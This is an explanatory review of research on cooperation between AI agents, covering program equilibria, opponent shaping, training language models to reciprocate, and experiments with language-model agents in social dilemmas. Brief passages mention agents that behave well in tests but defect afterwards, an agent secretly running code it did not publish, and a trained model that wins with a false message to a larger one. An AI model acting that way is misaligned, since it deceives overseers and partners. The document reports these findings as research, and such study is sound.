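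When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every program in the chain has a chance ε of ending it. If ε is 1%, the chain contains 100 programs on average, and the chance that it continues beyond 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the choice of the one it simulated. Both players therefore always cooperate and each get 2.

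If you submit a program that always defects, your opponent cooperates with probability ε without running a simulation, and you get 3. Otherwise, it simulates your program, the simulation shows defection, and it defects too, so you get 1. Your average is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, which is less than 2 as long as ε is below 1/2. At ε = 1%, you would get 1.02. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help. If your program cooperates with probability *q*, you average 1 + 2ε + *q*(1 − 2ε), which is highest at *q* = 1 when ε is below 1/2.

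Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round. The chance of another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the continuation probability δ. The requirement that ε be at most 1/2 therefore matches the earlier result that δ must be at least 1/2, though here the players meet only once.

With three players, the method may never finish running. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For small ε that is nearly two, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many layers of simulation to run, and each layer has fewer left to run than the one above it, so the process ends.

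The possibility of being simulated can also change an agent's behaviour. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which one agent can send $10 to another, the money triples on the way, and the second agent can return some of it. A selfish second agent would keep all $30, so the first sends nothing. But if the first agent may simulate the second before deciding, the second can't tell whether it is in the simulation. If it is, keeping everything would lead the first agent to send no real money, so the second has a reason to return some.

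### Proving that the other program will cooperate

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed programs that reason about each other through mathematical proof. The basic version cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit this program, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

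The program cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is less obvious. Each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on whether the other finds a proof about the first, so both might seem bound to get stuck and defect. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem. By this result in logic, if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate. The mathematician Andrew Critch later showed that this still works if the programs check only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough.

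The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Suppose a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program both defect, even though its rule sounds more trusting, because the same argument now makes defection self-fulfilling: each copy proves that both will defect, and so both do. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed that when this program meets the original one, the original defects and the more trusting one cooperates. They checked their results in the proof assistant Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents.

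### Strategies that language models write and read

Ordinary programs have struggled to analyse each other. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each entry received its opponent's code. The top three entries ignored the code and played at random. Language models can do better because they can read code and roughly predict what it will do.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the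 code.

They then had another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play ten rounds of the game. It did this ten times in a row, and saw its opponent's previous program before writing each new one. They told some agents just to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

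The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first of the ten contests and later relied mainly on past moves. Any cooperation may therefore be due as much to repeated play as to readable code.

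Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code. In each encounter, one side could split a sum equally or keep it all, and a language model read both texts and decided what that side would do. The most successful strategy shared with anyone who would share with it. It scored 59.1 in total, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Two other language models agreed with more than 96% of the decisions.

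Conditions in this tournament favoured cooperation. A player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, while in the matrix used here the ratio is two. The language model acting as judge also helped. When the winning strategy meets its copy, the text is equally consistent with both sharing and both taking, and the judge chose sharing. Even so, two strategies meant to defend cooperation took from each other, because one punished anyone who shared with takers and the other punished anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer.

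### When the code is a poor guide

Most advanced AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Publishing the weights doesn't show what the network will do. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible. Even for ordinary code, no general method can establish how every program will behave. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead proposes using language models as approximate interpreters, which is practical but doesn't provide certainty.

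Simulation is another possible answer, since you can run a network without understanding it. But a simulation shows only what an agent does in the simulated situation. An agent that can tell a test from a real interaction could cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. Duclaux and colleagues note that AI systems that recognise safety evaluations pose the same problem.

The published code may also differ from the code that runs. Suppose you publish a cooperative program but secretly run one that defects. The other side detects the switch with probability *q*. If it does, it defects and you get 1. Otherwise, it cooperates and you get 3. You average 3 − 2*q*, compared with 2 for running the program you published, so the other side must detect at least half of all such switches to deter you. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can always change what their programs do without changing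 what others observe, open code adds nothing, and only mutual defection is stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

Programs can cooperate with only partial information about each other. The same researchers simulated eight programs that had limited information about which program they faced. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing one they would want to cooperate with, removing 47% of the uncertainty led only to mutual defection. Removing 48% made full cooperation stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed to be only 50% sure required far less information, and programs that needed certainty required all of it. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an unproven assumption about some cases.

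Agents can guarantee that their published code is the code that runs by using a smart contract, a program that a public network of computers runs in full view. Cooper and colleagues list smart contracts among the things that program games could describe. However, smart contracts bring back an outside enforcer, the network, and can control only what the network controls, such as digital payments.

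Code also doesn't reveal everything its owner knows, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to programs that disclose private information only under set conditions, for instance if the other program will too.

### Threats, and a way to soften them

A program can commit its owner to a threat as well as to cooperation. Suppose that in the game of chicken your program reads the other program's code and chooses the best reply. The other owner can then submit a program that always goes straight. Your program will swerve, because you get 1 if you alone swerve and 0 if you crash, and the other owner will get 3. Your program's ability to read and respond to code makes you easier to exploit. Each owner therefore has a reason to submit a program that ignores the other's code and goes straight, and if both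 do so, they crash.

In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a partial remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement, for people who appoint delegates to play for them. It changes how the delegates play so that every player does at least as well as they would have otherwise, whatever the original outcome. For example, the owners could leave their programs' demands unchanged but replace the crash with something less harmful.

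*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds such improvements from programs that can renegotiate. The programs first work out the default outcome. If it is a crash, and both programs contain a suitable clause, they switch to an outcome that both players prefer. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player wants to include a clause that guarantees them at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In chicken that payoff is 1, the payoff for swerving alone, so neither driver ends up with 0.

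Renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver an average payoff of 2, but the drivers may disagree about which improvement to adopt.

Making a crash less harmful can also encourage harder bargaining. If each driver now gets 1 from a crash, a driver who goes straight gets 3 or 1, while a driver who swerves gets 2 or 1, so going straight no longer carries any risk. If both drivers always go straight, each gets 1, which is less than the 1.5 they averaged when they chose at random and sometimes crashed. So the improvement is safe only if the clause doesn't make either side more aggressive to begin with.

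## Can AI agents be trained to cooperate?

A programmer can write a short program that cooperates, but most advanced AI agents get their behaviour from training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher reward. When each agent's reward is its own payoff, agents that learn at the same time in the prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting.

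### Why independent learners defect

Suppose you cooperate with probability *p* and the other player with probability *q*. With the payoffs in the first matrix, your average payoff is 1 − *p* + 2*q*, because cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2. Raising *p* by 0.1 lowers your payoff by 0.1 whatever *q* is, so every learning step lowers *p*. The other player's learning lowers *q* in the same way.

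If two agents each start out cooperating with probability 0.9, each gets an average payoff of 1.9. When both drop to 0.8, each gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.2 from the other's, so both payoffs fall to 1.8. Neither agent learns from the loss, because its own change didn't cause it. Both keep cooperating less until they always defect and get 1.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the game repeats, but learners still have to find it. Let *r* be how much more likely your partner is to cooperate after you cooperate than after you defect, and let δ be the probability of another round. Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 now and raises your expected payoff in the next round, if it happens, by 2*r*, so it is worthwhile only if 2δ*r* is above 1. At δ = 0.96, *r* must be above 0.52. If your partner's probabilities of cooperating after each of your moves were random numbers between 0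 and 1, *r* would be that high only about 11% of the time. Defecting is therefore usually the better reply early in training, when agents act more or less at random. Once both agents always defect, neither rewards the other for cooperating.

### Taking the other agent's learning into account

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed the LOLA method, which treats an agent's partner as a learner. An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour to do better against its partner's current behaviour, whereas a LOLA agent calculates how the partner will change in the partner's next learning step and adjusts its own behaviour to influence that change. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a potential partner.

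If one number describes each agent's behaviour, the two learning rules are:

- Ordinary learner: change in *p* = α × ∂V₁/∂*p*
- LOLA: change in *p* = α × (∂V₁/∂*p* + η × ∂V₁/∂*q* × ∂²V₂/∂*p*∂*q*)

V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected payoffs, α and η are the sizes of their learning steps, and ∂V₁/∂*p* is the rate at which V₁ changes as *p* rises. LOLA's extra term multiplies how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 cooperates more by how much a rise in *p* strengthens agent 2's incentive to cooperate.

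In a single round, the second effect is zero. Agent 2's payoff is 1 − *q* + 2*p*, so cooperating lowers it by 1 whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 can raise that payoff but can't give agent 2 a reason to cooperate, so LOLA agents defect too.

In a repeated game, agent 1 can also learn how responsive to be. If its responsiveness is *r*, agent 2 gains 2δ*r* − 1 by cooperating in a given round. At δ = 0.96, this is −1 when *r* is 0 and +0.92 when *r* is 1. A higher *r* strengthens agent 2's incentive to cooperate, which benefits agent 1, so the extra term increases *r* and agent 1 learns to reciprocate out of self-interest.

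Foerster and colleagues tested this with the payoffs of the first matrix minus 3; the figures here add the 3 back. Over 50 training runs at δ = 0.96, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 per round and had an 81% chance of playing tit-for-tat. Ordinary learners averaged 1.02 and had a 21% chance. The researchers also paired the two types, with these payoffs for you:

| | Other is an ordinary learner | Other uses LOLA |
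|---|---|---|
| **You are an ordinary learner** | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| **You use LOLA** | 1.72 | 1.96 |

An agent does better using LOLA whatever the other agent uses. A more elaborate agent, which assumed that its partner used LOLA, scored only 1.83 against a LOLA agent, so anticipating LOLA in this way had no benefit.

LOLA has practical weaknesses. In its basic form, each agent needs access to its partner's parameters, the numbers that determine the partner's behaviour. In a grid game used by Foerster and colleagues, an agent that takes a coin of the other agent's colour gains 1 point and the other agent loses 2. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer their partner's parameters from its play. *COLA* (2022) also points out that LOLA is inconsistent, because each agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner,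 which is false when both use LOLA.

### Simulated worlds

Cooperation in real life usually takes a long series of actions that an agent has to learn to carry out, rather than the single move of a matrix game. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied this problem in simple video games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other for a while. Agents that learned independently became more aggressive when apples were scarce. In Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching their prey together than alone.

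Gathering and Wolfpack can both have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. This is because larger networks helped agents learn the harder behavior in each game, which was aiming at a rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. The payoff matrix alone is therefore not enough to predict whether more capable learners will cooperate more.

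### Extortion that turns into cooperation

Later methods let agents discover opponent shaping through experience. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents over many consecutive games against partners that learned between games. Each agent saw the whole history and was trained to maximise its total reward across the games, so it could learn that its behaviour in one game changed its partner's behaviour in later ones.

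These shaping agents learned to extort ordinary learners by making cooperation worthwhile for them while keeping most of the gain. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating. In a group of only shaping agents trained from scratch, the agents kept defecting against each other. Cooperation required a mixed group, in which ordinary learners gave the shaping agents a reason to stop defecting, and other shaping agents gave them a reason to stop extorting.

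The result also held in a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and players can temporarily freeze each other. Agents from mixed groups shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. However, agents that trained only with ordinary learners left those partners to do more of the cleaning.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with standard reinforcement learning, just by varying their partners. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed strategy chosen at random. The agents weren't told which they were facing, so they had to work out their partner's strategy during the game and adapt. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told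 the agents whom they were playing, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

The researchers also tested the explanation step by step. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a second agent against it, and the second learned to extort the first. Two agents that had learned extortion this way became cooperative when trained against each other. Weis and colleagues think the approach could suit language models, which already adapt to what they read and learn from varied data, but so far they have shown it only for small networks in one game. Every match lasted exactly 100 rounds, so an agent that could keep count would have a reason to defect near the end.

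### A simpler rule for reciprocity

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a rule that is cheap to compute. An action's advantage for an agent is how much better the agent does after that action than it does on average in the same situation. Their rule adds a term to the usual learning signal that is proportional to:

(sum of the agent's own past advantages, with recent ones counting most) × (the other agent's advantage now)

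If things have been going well for the agent, this term makes it more likely to take actions that help the other agent, and less likely if they have been going badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's extra term has a similar form under certain conditions.

The rule was also tested in a game where seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where acting at random scores 0, the best of ten trained agents scored 1.63 and the best rival method scored 0.94.

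### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning overrides the human norms that language models pick up from text. They trained several families of models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on three games, and all of them ended up playing greedily.

In the hardest game, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. After exchanging messages, the players simultaneously demand a number of coins. If the demands add up to more than ten, the coins are split in proportion to the demands. If the player with the winning hand always takes all ten, each player averages 50 per round, because each wins half the time. If both always demand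 all ten, each gets five coins and averages 27.5. Greedy models told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all ten coins.

The researchers compared three ways of training the same small Qwen model, with eight runs of each. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Trained on | With its own kind | Against a greedy model | Greedy model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
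| The sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Its own payoff, with advantage alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of payoffs were the best partners but also the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with advantage alignment earned less jointly but lost little to greedy models. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

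A harder test is whether a new agent can learn to exploit one that is no longer being trained. Piche and colleagues trained a small model against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win, sometimes with the false message that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. When they instead trained a new agent against the advantage-alignment model, the new agent learned to cooperate because cooperation brought the highest reward.

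The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and the same settings failed completely on another model, Olmo 3. Training also requires access to both agents' rewards, which rival companies might not share. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models can use shaping to steer other learners towards outcomes that favour the models themselves, as well as towards mutual benefit.

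### Training language models to care about more than their own payoff

Another approach is to change what the agent values. If the agent values the sum of the two payoffs, which is 2 + *p* + *q* in the standard matrix, raising *p* now raises its reward. The agent doesn't have to value the other player's payoff as much as its own. If it gives that payoff a weight of *w*, cooperating changes its reward by 2*w* − 1, so it will cooperate if *w* is above 1/2.

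In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with several rewards. These included the model's own payoff, a "utilitarian" reward equal to the sum of both players' payoffs, and a "deontological" reward that subtracted 3 whenever the model defected against a partner that had just cooperated.

The model that maximised its own payoff learned to defect even against tit-for-tat, although cooperating in a long game would have earned it 3 per round instead of 1. The reward for each move was that round's payoff, which left out the partner's later retaliation. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the deontological model almost never broke its rule. Retraining a selfish model with either the utilitarian or the deontological reward also made it much more cooperative.

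The researchers then tested the models on four new games, including the stag hunt and chicken. The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the game or its partner's last move, even in a game where defecting would have produced a higher total payoff. It had apparently learned to cooperate, which was the right choice in training, rather than to maximise the total payoff. Swapping the meanings of the two action labels used in training also changed the models' behaviour, a sign that what they had learned was partly tied to the labels.

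*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the new games were too similar to the training game to prove that the values generalise. *Pedagogical Games* offers stronger evidence. It reports that training a language model only on numerical games, without any moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive settings. Harmful actions fell only when the training used repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pool. The training game may therefore matter as much as the reward.

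### What competition does to each approach

Training an agent on the players' summed payoffs changes its preferences. Opponent shaping leaves the agent self-interested but leads it to reciprocate, which changes its partner's incentives. This difference matters if users switch to whichever agents earn the most.

The coin game figures in the last table give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a fraction *x* of agents were trained on summed payoffs, the rest are greedy, and partners meet at random. The first group would average 17.5 + 32.4*x* and the greedy agents 27.5 + 23.1*x*. The greedy agents earn more at every value of *x*, so they would spread even from a tiny minority. If the first group used advantage alignment instead, it would average 26.2 + 15.4*x* and the greedy agents 27.5 + 2.5*x*. These reciprocators would earn more than the greedy agents once they made up about 10% of the population,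 though the exact threshold is uncertain because results varied widely between training runs.

Tewolde and colleagues make the related criticism that prompting and fine-tuning for cooperation depend on well-meaning users and companies. The same tools can also produce selfish agents. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), for example, used one procedure to train some versions of GPT-4o towards selfish choices and others towards moral ones. Tewolde and colleagues favour changing the game through repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts. When they simulated populations in which higher-earning models became more common, this competition increased cooperation under those mechanisms.

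Incentives, however, do little in a one-off encounter between strangers with no mediator or contract, where only an agent's preferences can lead it to cooperate. They also give little protection to partners that don't retaliate. In the coin game, the advantage-alignment model averaged 44.9 against unconditional cooperators, which scored 37.1.

A preference can also allow for retaliation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes earlier findings that ethical constraints can make models easier to exploit, but this depends on the constraint. Tennant and colleagues' deontological rule forbids defecting against a cooperator but permits defecting against a defector, and in the new games the model mostly defected against defectors. Such an agent does not exploit cooperators that cannot punish it, and it is harder to exploit than one that always cooperates. Its owner could still earn more by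 removing the rule where partners can't retaliate, so competition would give owners a reason to remove it in the cases where it does the most good.

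## Do today's language-model agents cooperate with each other?

Companies sell general-purpose language models that users can run as agents without first training them to cooperate. How much these models cooperate with each other depends heavily on their instructions, the rules of the game and their partners. When researchers tell recent models to maximise their own points in a one-off dilemma, the models nearly always defect, but they mostly cooperate once they can sign contracts. Without the instruction to maximise their own points, many models split costs equally, even when paying helps nobody.

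### One-off dilemmas and four remedies

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before answering. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of players three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

The models played four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. In a three-player public goods game, a player who contributes gives up 1, and each of the three players gets 0.5. In a trust game, one player can invest, and the other then either shares the proceeds, leaving 10 each, or keeps all 20. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. If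 both name $5, both get $5, but a player who undercuts to $4 gets $6, and repeated undercutting leads to $2 each.

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that universal defection gives 0 and universal cooperation gives 1. In the repetition and reputation games, each round was followed by another with probability 0.8, and players could see the last three rounds.

| | All six models equally common | After selection for high earners |
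|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners shown | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, with only the partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated often. The others exploited it, and it scored −0.13, less than it would have got if every model had defected.

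The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to models that earn more. Each model starts with an equal share of the population, and its share grows if it earns more than average. This process drives out the remaining cooperators when there is no mechanism, but with repetition it drives out models that are bad at reciprocating. In the final population, the average agent scores 0.99, while GPT-4o would score 0.64 and Qwen 0.62. The simulated users could choose only among these six models, and nobody could train a new one to exploit the winners.

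In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, but some require much more of the players. Mediation and contracts need only one good proposal. Each model made a proposal, and the players then voted. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70–90% of the time. A good contract also makes it easy to decide whether to cooperate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Mediators scored lower partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to them.

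Repetition and reputation work only if players keep rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. In the reputation setting, the models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They cooperated less when another round was more likely, even though this should make a good reputation more valuable. Showing the earlier partners' records should help players recognise justified punishment, but it seemed to do more harm than good, though the error ranges of the two reputation scores overlap.

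### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering free-ride more than ordinary ones. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share one pool, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. Agents could also choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members couldn't. The prompt didn't give the agents a goal.

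Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar experiment. None of the four ordinary models free-rode (contributed five tokens or fewer). OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode 69% of the time, while o1-preview free-rode 51% of the time. To enforce cooperation, people punished more often than they rewarded, but all the models preferred rewards, even though a token spent on a reward added only one token to the recipient's payoff and a token spent on punishment removed three.

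These results don't establish that reasoning was the cause. The reasoning models differed from the ordinary ones in other ways, and o1-preview played only one run. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning effort, giving 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the high setting also had only one run.

Larger comparisons don't show that reasoning generally makes models more selfish. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 models with publicly downloadable weights on six games. On a scale from 0 (the best outcome for the group) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), reasoning versions scored only 0.02 higher than non-reasoning versions, and the margin of error included zero. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-off games, Gemini 3 Flash almost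 always defected, with or without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because companies now train even ordinary models on text written by reasoning models.

The type of game mattered much more. In one of Kumar and colleagues' games, a player's payoff was twice the lowest effort in the group minus the player's own effort. As in the stag hunt, the only obstacle is distrust, and the players came close to the group's best outcome 64% of the time. In another game, ten players took units from a common pool, and the researchers tripled what was left and divided it equally. A player who took a unit gained 1 and lost only 0.3 from their share of the pool, so everyone was tempted to take more. The players came close to the best outcome only 0.5% of the time. But models can fail even when distrust is the only obstacle. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better equilibrium in Tewolde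 and colleagues' stag hunt.

### Partners, reputations and faces

Newer models distinguish sharply between good and bad partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Some partners were generous, rewarding cooperation and forgiving some defections. Others were extortionate, cooperating just enough to encourage the model to cooperate while taking more of the gain. The researchers described each partner to the model beforehand as cooperative, competitive or unknown, and showed it a picture of the partner's face after every round. A cooperative face, for instance, looked regretful after the partner exploited the model.

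Taken together, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive. Faces had no significant overall effect on these models, though they had influenced an older group (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o). The newer models also understood the payoffs better. In a control game where cooperating was always best, they cooperated every time and the older models about 60% of the time.

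Reputation affected behaviour more clearly here than in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a label such as "cooperative" is easier to use than a list of past moves. The models' own reputations were also not at stake.

The companies' models differed in the last round. Against generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation and otherwise took the partner's face into account. Someone who knows they are facing Claude could therefore exploit it in the last round, when it can no longer retaliate.

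### When a longer memory hurts

Players in a repeated game need some memory of what their partners did, but language models often cooperated less when they could see more of the past in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Seven open-weight models played copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma and the three other games above. Each game lasted up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. A longer visible history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

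In theory, extra memory shouldn't prevent cooperation, since tit-for-tat uses only the previous round and players can ignore the rest. The researchers attribute the decline in cooperation to the way a single defection stays on the record for many rounds and keeps provoking retaliation. To test whether the record's contents or its length mattered, they kept the length the same but replaced the contents with invented cooperation, which restored much of the lost cooperation. Having the models answer without reasoning often reduced the decline too.

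The researchers also trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term gains in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. They chose the examples for their reasoning, not the action taken, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate.

### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

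Agents can also cooperate out of habit, largely regardless of incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,950 games in which six players tried to prevent a shared loss. Each player started with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, every player lost all their remaining units with probability *p*.

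If everyone pays an equal share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 40(1 − *p*). Paying therefore gives the group a higher average payoff only if *p* is above 1/2. In an earlier experiment where people played by the same rules, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10% risk.

Four of the five models paid about 20 at every risk level above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually paid much more. Strong risk aversion could explain paying 20 at low risk, but it can't explain paying when there is no risk. The table shows what each model paid at zero risk, first with the ordinary prompt and then with neutral wording and a statement that only the player's own cash payoff mattered.

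| | Ordinary prompt | Neutral wording, selfish goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Neutral wording alone changed little, so most of the change came from the stated goal. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from paying little at 10% risk to paying its full share at 90%. When the researchers asked separately which plan had the higher average payoff, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, but they still paid nearly the same amount at every risk level above zero.

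Paying exactly a fair share also leaves no margin for error. Qwen agents usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so all-Qwen groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached it, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games.

Selection for high earners helped the group only in some populations. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen, because whoever pays least in a single group always earns most when all six face the same loss. At 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time under selection, compared with 76% if the researchers picked a model at random. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, a free rider's rivals could do well in other groups, and selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

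### Newer models and shared resources

Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, both more recent than any model in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, still struggle to preserve a shared resource. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested them and six other models in two simulated worlds based on games that earlier researchers used to train agents. In one, someone must clean a river before apples grow, and in the other, an orchard regrows only if agents leave some apples. Five agents played five trials on the same map, without talking, and had to discover hidden rules such as which tools removed which waste.

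In teams of identical agents, Opus 5.5 did best in both worlds. In the river world, with nearly every model, fewer agents did the cleaning over time, as agents noticed that others would do it. In the orchard, every team eventually ate all the apples. Opus 5.5 teams made them last longest, but from the third trial their agents began to give up on restraint. One wrote in its notes: "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

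The researchers then put five different models in one team. In the river world, one agent can keep the water clean for everyone, and Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while others nearly stopped. The team collected more apples than any team of identical agents except the all-Opus team, but Opus earned far less than it had in that team. In the orchard, one agent's restraint can't protect the trees from four others. Opus soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the team stripped the trees as fast as the less restrained models did in teams of their own. Guo and colleagues tried only three maps for each world, so the rankings are less certain than the general pattern.

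### How much do games reveal?

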